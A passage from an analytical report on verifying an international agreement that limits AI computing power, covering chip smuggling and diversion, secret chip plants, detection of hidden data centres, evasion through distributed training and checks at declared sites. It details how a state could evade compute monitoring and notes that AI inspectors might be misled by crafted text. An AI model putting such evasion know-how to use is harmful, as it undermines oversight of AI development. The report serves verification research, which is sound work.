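Export enforcement is also much weaker than a joint inventory would be. Grunewald and Fist report that the responsible US agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a US–China agreement limit its investigations inside China. American chip companies have little legal incentive to find out where their products end up. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so buyers there have had little to fear from their own government. Under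 a verified agreement to limit computing power, inspectors would work inside China and compare Chinese registers with manufacturers' records, and a government that had signed would at least have to hide this trade from them.

Other differences would make a state's diversion harder to detect than smuggling. Smugglers have to find customers, which is how reporters found many of them. A state could hold back chips it already controlled without moving them across a border or advertising them. Trade records would reveal little of this, and they reveal little of the smuggling either. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia processors between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or around half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case alone.

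Chips already smuggled into China would also complicate the opening inventory, because sellers' records place them outside China. If China left all 660,000 H100e off its register in 2029, they would make up 0.33% of the scenario's world stock, well inside Plan A's range. Owners might be more willing to declare them if the agreement promised not to punish the original smuggling.

### New chips and secret factories

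Once the agreement is in force, a cheating state could also try to divert chips as they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to prevent this, because few companies can make the essential parts. Chips could still disappear in transit, and a thief would need fewer of them as the compute required for a violation fell.

The loss rate would have to stay very low. If factories made 50 million H100e a year and 0.1% went missing, a secret project would gain 50,000 a year and need 30 years to match the 1.5 million in Plan A's median. At a loss rate of 1%, it would need three years.

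US authorities have reportedly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers (Crouse 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, citing Reuters). For chips already in data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that existing security might be enough to prevent physical theft if countries worked together. That security would be much less effective against a host government that wanted to remove the chips secretly.

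A secret chip plant would be more serious than a single theft because it could keep producing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Few people have the necessary skills, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of people able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture in the hundreds to thousands, and proposes confirming that they are not working on secret projects. Intelligence agencies could also look for purchases of raw materials and components, and the paper estimates that they could start within a year.

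This protection would weaken if developers could build dangerous AI with less compute, because simpler chips from a smaller plant might then be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a plant to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden plants. They recommend tracking chip-making machines as well as chips.

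Under-reporting at a known plant is probably a more realistic danger than a secret plant, especially in China. When a Chinese company designs a chip, a Chinese plant makes it and a Chinese state firm buys it, no foreign company has records to compare with the plant's. Inspectors would have to measure production themselves, including the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If a plant reported a yield of 40% when the true figure was 44%, it would have 10% more usable chips than it declared. Inspectors would need to count and test the rejects to detect this.

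### How a hidden stock shrinks

A secret project without new supplies would gradually lose chips to wear. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter suggested, from impression rather than data, that most AI processors break after about five years of use. If that is right, little of a stock in constant use would survive Plan A's ten-year delay. If only 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 1.5 million H100e would fall to about 890,000 after five years and 520,000 after ten. Unused chips in storage should last longer.

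Obsolescence takes effect more slowly, because a working chip does as much arithmetic as it did when new. CNAS's estimate for 2024 assumed that about a third of smuggled chips were A100s, a model Nvidia had launched four years earlier. Buyers still wanted them, even though 400 A100s equal only 126 H100e under Epoch's conversion.

Ageing undeclared chips also become a smaller share of the total if the declared stock keeps growing, as it would under Plan A. In the same discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project acknowledged that a secret project with 100,000 processors would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a significant one if governments had dismantled the chip industry.

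Better AI methods could more than make up for chips wearing out. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a secret project that adopted the improvements while losing a tenth of its chips annually could still do 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. Wear would do little to limit what hidden chips could do unless the agreement also slowed research into better methods or kept the results from the people running the project.

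## Finding secret data centres

Hidden chips are useful for training only if they are installed somewhere with enough electricity and cooling. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the group's draft agreement, and expects the number to fall as chips break and inspectors keep looking. Ten thousand H100e in one building would be close to the smallest installation that analysts can recognise in satellite images, while half a million older chips would use as much electricity as half a million American homes.

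### Electricity

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the total at about 1 kilowatt per chip in normal use, and cooling adds 30% to 110%. A large, purpose-built data centre would probably be near the low end. At that level, 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts (MW) and 500,000 about 660 MW.

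Newer chips do more work for the same power. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre database, estimates that the site held 199,000 H100e in September 2026, with 237 MW of power for its computers. Epoch expects it to hold 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power needed for each H100e from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. The table adds 30% for cooling in every case.

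| Hardware | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 130 MW | 660 MW |
| Air-cooled servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips | 83 MW | 410 MW |
| The mix of chips that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028 | 57 MW | 280 MW |

Parshall estimates that about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw 150 MW or more on average. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would use nearly as much power as the smallest of them, and one with 500,000 would use more than four times as much as the smallest. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, which had cost $18 billion to build by the time of the report, uses 691 MW, according to Epoch's figures in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Hiding 500,000 H100s in one place would therefore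 mean hiding a site that uses about as much power as Prometheus.

A state might put the chips inside an existing factory, whose own power use would mask theirs. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticed if it exceeded a fifth of the factory's own. A load of 130 MW would then need a factory that uses at least 650 MW, and even the 2028 chips would need one that uses about 285 MW. The United States has so few candidates that inspectors could visit them all. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, so visiting fifty sites would take two and a half years. China has more heavy industry, so its list would be longer.

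The project could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a secret supply for 100,000 H100e is physically possible. Generating power on its own would keep the load off the public grid, but the project would have to hide a power station as well as a data centre.

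Efficiency gains help a secret project less than the table suggests. The same paper estimates that the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. But if the agreement cuts off new supplies, a project has to keep running the chips it hid at the start, and its electricity use stays high for as long as they last.

### What satellite images can reveal

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to shed about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of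 larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a whole installation of 100 would fit into a shipping container.

The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better, but that methods that work on ordinary sites may fail when an owner tries to hide one. They cannot rule out a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. More efficient chips also increase how much compute fits under 10 MW, from roughly 7,500 H100e with H100 servers and their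 cooling to about 18,000 with the 2028 chip mix.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large US sites on Epoch's public map of data centres at its launch held about 2.5 million H100e, or about 15% of the total that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. TechSpot mistook this mapped share for the hidden share. The 15% is not a detection rate either, because most of the remaining chips are probably in data centres that nobody has tried to hide and Epoch has not tried to map.

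Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, databases, social media and satellite images as its sources of leads. The researchers then use images, permits and company documents to work out each site's size. For Prometheus, they combined land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment. A secret project would announce nothing and publish no permits, so analysts would have to find it without most of these leads. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists values satellite images because they provide a check that does not depend on what companies and local authorities publish.

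Public coverage of China is much poorer. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on Epoch's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes the small number to what researchers can verify from open sources. Even good images give only rough measurements. TechSpot reported that Epoch's estimates of a site's capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the cooling fans run. Analysts might therefore be unable to tell a site with 100,000 H100e from one with 200,000.

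Infrared sensors could help governments find secret data centres by detecting their heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising for sites that look ordinary from above. They also point out that a state could evade the sensors by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. Instruments that detect underground construction would help only partly, because they may not distinguish a data centre from a tunnel or bunker built for another purpose.

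### Meters and purchase records

Power companies already search for customers who hide their consumption. They compare the electricity entering a branch of the grid with the total on the customers' meters. The two should be equal, apart from small losses. If a substation sends out 500 MW and the meters account for 370 MW, someone is using the other 130 MW.

This has worked on a large scale. Parshall reports that illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. That is an average of 97 MW, about the load of 100,000 H100e, and it was spread over some 4,000 sites. The power company, BC Hydro, located the theft by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices and cut it by more than 80%.

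BC Hydro wanted to find the thieves, but a power company in a cheating state would help hide the load. Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own territory with meters it trusts. Foreign inspectors would need to install their own meters at substations, or at least check the existing ones, and few governments would readily allow this on a national grid.

Inspectors also can't tell from an accurate reading what the electricity is used for. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. Grid data would therefore give inspectors only a list of sites to examine.

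Purchases can narrow the list of possible sites, because a large data centre needs transformers, cooling plant and networking equipment as well as chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs records with the needs of declared sites and asking banks to report unusual payments. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes combining building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and records of water use. Most of the sources it names are American, and a government can keep such records secret or falsify them.

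Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much this kind of evidence misses. The cases in indictments and press reports add up to less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China.

Communications are probably the weakest sign of a secret data centre. A data centre that serves millions of users exchanges data with them constantly, but one that only trains a model can do most of its work internally. Koopmanschap and Barten expect concealment to suppress the signals that eavesdroppers rely on, and they don't estimate how large a data centre would have to be for interception to reveal it. Interception would be more useful against the people running the project, who have to talk to suppliers and superiors.

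### Insiders and intelligence agencies

A large site needs many workers. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician about once a year. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 17 repairs a day, and 500,000 would need more than 80. Builders, electricians and guards would also know that the site exists, even if nobody told them its purpose.

Governments can pay such people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2016 three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. But the government they reported to protected them, whereas an engineer at a secret military site would be reporting their own government to its rival and might have no safe way to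 make contact. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff, but these would reach people from an undeclared site only if they also work, or once worked, somewhere that inspectors visit.

States can use spies and intercepted messages to look for secret data centres without the host's permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that states could be using spies for this within a year. Baker and colleagues add that other parties would find it hard to verify what an intelligence agency reports, because the agency has to protect its sources. An accusation based on a secret informant may therefore convince one government but leave the others unsure, which would also make it harder for the parties to decide how to respond.

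Nuclear arms control combines intelligence with inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency receives tips from national intelligence agencies, compares them with its own information and then investigates the suspect site. Inspectors could not search a whole country without such tips, and the agencies usually cannot enter the site themselves. An AI inspectorate would need both intelligence and the right to inspect a site before the host could remove the chips.

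### How the chance of discovery builds up

If a secret project faces the same chance of discovery, h, in every year it operates, it stays hidden for one year with probability 1 − h, for two years with probability (1 − h)², and for T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If h is 20%, the chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
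|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 36% | 8% | under 1% |

Even a modest chance of detection each year would expose most long projects, but a project that needs only two years will more likely than not stay hidden unless that yearly chance, h, is about 30% or more.

Nobody knows h, the yearly chance of detection, and that uncertainty makes long concealment more likely than the formula implies. Suppose h is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The chance of a project remaining hidden for ten years is then about 31%, almost three times what it would be if h were known to be 20%, the average of the two. Easily found projects tend to be detected early, so nearly all those still hidden after ten years are the hard-to-find ones. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about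 secret projects and remain substantially uncertain about their estimates.

The yearly chance would also change over a project's life. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models this for secret nuclear programmes by making the chance of detection depend on the technological gap between those who search and those who hide. The model multiplies the rate at which states start secret programmes by the chance of missing them, and adds up the results over time. Its calibration looks optimistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, and the paper takes this to imply that inspectors would miss only 10% of undeclared enrichment. Accounting for material at a known plant is much easier than finding an unknown one.

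Analysts can overestimate their chance of finding a secret data centre when they combine methods. If satellites, grid data and informants each have a 50% chance of exposing a project, and they succeed or fail independently, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. But a host can weaken several methods at once, which makes it more likely that all three will miss the project.

But suppose that half of all secret projects are well hidden and each method has a 20% chance of finding them, while the other half are badly hidden and each method has an 80% chance. Each method still succeeds 50% of the time on average. All three fail against 51% of the well-hidden projects and about 1% of the others, or 26% overall. That is about twice the 12.5% we would calculate by treating the methods as independent.

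The second case is more realistic. A site under a military base with its own power supply would be harder to photograph, would not appear in grid data and would have vetted staff. The methods also rely on some of the same leads. If analysts examine a satellite image only because an informant told them where to look, the image can confirm the tip but adds little chance of finding a site that no informant mentions.

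### The record of secret weapons programmes

States have hidden large weapons programmes from treaty partners before. The table shows how many years passed from the start of the violation, or of construction, until outsiders had strong evidence. Several dates are approximate.

| Programme | Size | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites | About 14, from 1975 | A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 |
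| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Several thousand people at several sites | About 9, from 1982 | Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3, to 2009 | Western intelligence found it, and Iran declared it shortly before they went public |
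| Syria's reactor | One reactor of about 25 MW of heat | About 6, to 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging case, because so many people kept it secret for so long. The 1972 convention that banned such weapons had no inspectors, and the work resembled legitimate medical research. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than sixty people and gave Western governments strong grounds for suspicion, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and the dispute lasted for years.

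Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but they checked the material that Iraq had declared, while other buildings at the same centre housed secret work. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, according to Baker, and the failure to detect this work led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably.

American analysts had noticed the building in Syria in satellite images before 2007, but they could not tell what it was for until they saw photographs from inside. A large data centre might pose the same problem, because an image can show a big building with a lot of cooling without showing what it is used for.

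These five facilities and programmes stayed hidden for a total of about 34 years before they were discovered, which suggests a yearly chance of discovery of about 15%. At that rate, a project would have a 20% chance of lasting ten years. But this calculation suffers from selection bias because it includes only programmes that somebody found. Including one more that has stayed secret for 20 years would lower the estimate to five discoveries in 54 years, or 9% a year, and raise the chance of lasting ten years to 38%. No study of known programmes can rule out such a case.

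The historical record can also be biased in the other direction, because historians write less about programmes that intelligence agencies stopped early than about those that grew large or lasted a long time. Baker's wider review of nuclear treaties finds that inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but that outsiders discovered the weapons programmes, or states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. The strongest inspection systems have no known major failures, although they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging for systems that also search for undeclared sites, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often such systems work.

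AI facilities would be easier to find than secret nuclear or biological facilities in some respects. A site with 100,000 H100s would give off about five times as much heat as Syria's reactor was designed to produce, and that reactor never ran, so it gave off none. Centrifuge plants and biological laboratories also need far less electricity than AI facilities, relative to their size and importance.

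Other differences from nuclear programmes make secret data centres easier to hide. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and inspectors can find traces of them on surfaces long after the work has stopped. Chips leave no comparable traces, so once a state has removed them, inspectors may find an empty hall with a large power connection, and the trained model could already be on a disk somewhere else. A forbidden data centre could also pass as normal among the hundreds of legitimate ones above 10 MW, and the researchers can work far from the chips.

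Outsiders discovered Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor while they were still under construction. A state that installed its chips in an existing industrial building or an older data centre could avoid much of that risk. Many small sites might need no new construction.

The most important difference from nuclear programmes may be time. A nuclear programme usually takes many years, but Parshall calculates that at current rates of progress no developer should plan a training run longer than about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Under a halt like MIRI's, progress would be much slower and the limit would be about two years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20%, a run of four and a half months has a 92% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a two-year run 64%. Preparation before the run and further work after it would give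 investigators more time.

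## Training spread over many small sites

A state that can't hide 100,000 chips in one building might spread them over thousands of small sites. A site with 16 H100s draws about 21 kW including cooling, about 1/500 of the 10 MW at which analysts begin to recognise data centres from above. How much this helps the state depends on how well scattered chips can train one model and how long the state can keep so many sites secret.

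### How separate sites train one model

In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. Each site works out how its copy's weights should change, the sites average their changes, and every copy starts the next round with the same weights. Inside a data centre, chips make this exchange after every round, over links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more. A home connection typically uploads at about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at that speed, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

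Developers get around this by letting each site work alone for many rounds between exchanges and by compressing what the sites send. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such algorithms often reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500.

Spreading training over many sites produces a worse model for the same amount of computing. Copies that train separately become different from one another, and the average of two good models may be worse than either. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

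Small sites also have little memory. If a model is too large for one site, the developer can divide it among several, but they then have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. The developer can instead train a smaller model on far more data than suits its size, but this brings diminishing returns.

Splitting a training run across sites becomes a problem for inspectors only when the sites are small. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run divided among large data centres, and satellites could find every one of them.

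MIRI's draft agreement counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so its limit of 16 H100 equivalents prohibits unregistered training spread across many small sites. But as MIRI acknowledges, an evader could keep every site below the limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of a larger cluster. MIRI had assumed that links slower than 25 gigabits a second, which include almost all home connections, were too slow for training large models. Training methods that need less communication have undermined that assumption.

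*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part falls below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers break up bank deposits. A regulator could add the parts together if it received every company's records and knew who the real customers were.

### MIRI's simulator and the new memory limit

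Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to larger runs. MIRI summarised the results in April 2026 and released the full report on May 28. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that a well-funded developer uses ordinary internet connections, keeps every site at or below 16 H100e and has up to two years to finish training.

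The table shows what the hardware would cost under MIRI's earlier rule. The first column accounts for the efficiency lost by spreading the chips over many sites. The last column also accounts for the poor match between model size and data, so it gives the size of an ordinary, well-planned training run that would produce an equally good model.

| Training operations | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run |
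|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1) | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (threshold in California's law) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Crossing MIRI's limit is cheap, but the returns on further spending fall steeply. The cost rises almost ninefold between the last two rows, while the equivalent run grows by only 75%. The last column doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that scattered training can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. Its largest figure equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, although newer methods would get a better model from the same computing. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for models trained moderately past the ideal amount of data, because they are cheaper to run afterwards. That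 argument is hard to extend to the last row, where the model gets 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

The simulator also showed a weakness in the draft's definition of a cluster. A limit on processing power alone favours chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, because a site using them can hold a larger model without having to register. MIRI therefore extended the registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the April summary, this nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The full report also gives the fivefold increase in sites, but puts the increase in cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The new limit does not hinder the smallest violation, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, because Rahman's cheapest way of doing one already complies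 with it.

Rahman regards the general finding as robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ as very uncertain. The main efficiency estimates are fitted to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), while some simulated networks have up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator usually assumes that performance beyond the tested range gets worse than the experiments suggest, but three other assumptions favour the evader: it never runs out of fresh training data, it will train for years despite the growing risk of discovery, and all its sites finish each round together. For networks that divide the model among sites, a more cautious estimate of one efficiency loss roughly halves the size of the equivalent run at 2,000 sites.

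### What developers have trained so far

The largest training run that Rahman used to check the simulator produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ is about twice that, so estimating what it would take to cross the limit requires little extrapolation, but the 10²⁶ estimate is for a run about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's. Covenant-72B matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, and its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

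According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips each to a training run, and the resulting model resembled a good one from 2023 or 2024. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100e, so each participant would have been slightly above MIRI's limit and would have had to register. The run therefore does not show that sites below the limit can do the same.

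Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a later experiment with smaller sites, which divided a model with 100 billion parameters among single chips around the world and reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. This early run had not produced a finished model, so there is no evidence yet about quality. If the quality holds up, MIRI's memory limit may be weaker than it looks, because it works by forcing an evader to divide its model in this way or settle for a smaller one.

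Decentralised training runs are still much smaller than frontier ones. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the biggest models. Covenant-72B, which followed in 2026, falls within the range Epoch had already recorded. Since 2020 the scale of decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

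Epoch does not expect that to happen this decade, because it doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer project so far and had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Epoch calculates that a network with that much power could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

This forecast is less reassuring about states. Epoch thinks the methods would probably work at frontier scale, and a state that had kept chips out of the first count would not need volunteers, though it would have to keep its sites secret. The later stages of training are easier to spread across sites than the first, so a state that started from an existing model could skip the stage that is hardest to spread. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, has already coordinated more than 800 machines to generate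 practice answers used to improve an existing model.

### How one site could expose the rest

A scattered network gives inspectors more chances to detect it. Someone has to buy equipment for every site, install it, pay for its electricity and repair it. At the failure rate that Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a network of 5,000 sites with 16 chips each would have about 38 failures a day. One large data centre with the same number of chips would have as many failures, but a small team could deal with them without leaving the site.

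Using more sites makes a project much more likely to be exposed, even when each site is hard to find. Suppose that investigators have a 1% chance each year of finding any given site, and a 10% chance of tracing the network from a site they have found. Each site then has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the whole project. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs a few dozen sites, which would give about a 3% chance of exposure in a year. Five times as many sites would raise that to about 16%, so the memory limit would help more by making detection likelier than by raising the project's cost. With 5,000 sites, exposure within a year would be almost certain.

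Those chances are invented, and the sites would not be independent. A cover story that works at one location will probably work at others, so a carefully planned network could stay hidden longer than the calculation suggests. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret, but its April summary assumes tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians. Every case in the full report needs fewer than 5,000 sites, and the smallest needs so few that a handful of trusted people could run it.

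Rahman rates both a chip registry with location checks and a whistleblower programme as highly effective against private developers, but rates no measure above medium against a state, and whistleblower programmes low. A company that spent $441 million on undeclared chips would leave financial records for auditors to find, while a government could keep its purchases out of ordinary accounts. Inspectors would also learn little from monitoring internet traffic, because so much of it is encrypted and a site can run on an ordinary household connection.

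A registry would help because training across many sites wastes computing power, so an evader would need more chips than at a single site. Chips that reported their location would help further, since inspectors would notice if a large number stopped reporting. Most existing chips lack this feature, and an evader could combine them with newer ones until the older ones wore out.

Challenge inspections would be too few to cover more than a tiny part of a large network, so inspectors would need a lead. They would also have to visit several suspected sites at once, because newer training methods tolerate the loss of individual sites and closing them one by one might not stop the run.

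Spreading chips over many small sites is more practical for a small stock than a large one. Plan A's median estimate is 1.5 million hidden H100e, and a state would need almost 94,000 sites to keep that many in groups of 16. It could use fewer, larger sites, which would be more efficient, but each would be an unregistered cluster above the limit. Inspectors could then prove a violation by finding a single site, without having to link it to any other.

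### Lower limits and ordinary computers

Governments could lower the limit until an evader needed an unmanageable number of small sites. If the limit were 4 H100e instead of 16, a network would need at least four times as many sites for the same number of chips. But the rule would then cover every standard server with eight H100s, including those in universities and small companies. A limit of one H100e would start to cover workstations with several powerful graphics cards.

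The current limits exempt nearly all such owners. Rahman notes that research workstations, single AI servers and the computers studios use to render films fall well below the new memory limit. Shavit's (2023) proposal for monitoring large training runs also excluded consumer devices.

That exemption is safe only if ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of laptops already contain small AI processors that sit idle most of the day. It proposes using them to run models, which is much easier to spread over separate devices than training. Plan A's designers estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports this estimate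 and says the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many devices, but not secretly.

The estimate is based on today's devices and methods. If methods improved threefold each year, the share needed to train an equally capable model would fall to about 1% or less after two years. Plan A would restrict such improvements, but it also predicts that AI will speed up the economy, which might lead factories to make many more devices. If production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would have governments either cap the output of consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Buyers would not need a licence, though they might pay more. Even without an AI boom, Astral Codex Ten predicts that consumer computing power will reach that level in the mid-2030s, halfway through Plan A's proposed delay.

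Some critics think that governments could not stop there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that computing for AI is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. MIRI's proposal and Plan A would not yet require that much control, because a few companies make nearly all the specialised chips and ordinary devices are much less useful for training. Mueller's objection would become more accurate as improvements let smaller and slower machines do the training.

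Some developers want those improvements. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents training on consumer hardware as a way for networks of smaller actors to build capable models without relying on the few companies that control large data centres. MIRI's proposed ban on such research would slow the spread of techniques useful to a secret project, but it would also stop people who want to make AI less concentrated.

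## Subverted security at declared data centres

A state could misuse the chips it has declared instead of hiding others. Those chips already have a building, power and cooling, and inspectors expect them to be busy. To do forbidden work on them, the state would have to disguise it as permitted work or tamper with the equipment that monitors the site. A thief could instead copy a finished model.

### Fingerprints and re-runs

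Inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing without reading the owner's commercial or military secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), an April paper from Oxford, proposes a gateway device for every data link between a cluster of chips and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya for MIRI, describes a complete inspection system around such devices and invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

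Both designs rely on hash functions, which turn any body of data into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint here. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a very different one. If the function is sound, nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint or find other data with the same fingerprint. An owner can therefore hand over a fingerprint to commit to a record without revealing its contents.

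Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a declared data centre. The question and the answer pass over a network link along with other traffic. A tap on the link fingerprints all the traffic in small batches, and inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the data on site, with a log of which job each batch belongs to.

Inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers in the same building. These computers confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the declared model on the same question and compare the answers. They also check that the job followed the rules, for example that the model is on an approved list, and inspectors see only whether the job passed.

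An owner that can't supply the data, or supplies data that don't match, has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the owner may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Governments would need to agree on how to tell cheating from false alarms.

Re-running works best against false labels. If an owner trains a forbidden model and logs the work as customer service, the declared model will not reproduce the traffic. The method is weaker when the log is accurate but the use is forbidden, as when an approved model helps run a covert propaganda campaign. The re-run reproduces the answer exactly, so somebody has to judge whether the rules allow the use. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect and suggests that AI inspectors could read the records inside the sealed room. Nobody has yet shown that such inspectors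 could resist text written to mislead them.

### How much a random sample catches

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would re-run a random sample. If they re-check a fraction f of all records and a violation affects n records, the chance that they re-check none of those n records is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the violation is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If inspectors re-check one record in a thousand and the violation affects 3,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%.

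| Share of records re-checked | Violation touches 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
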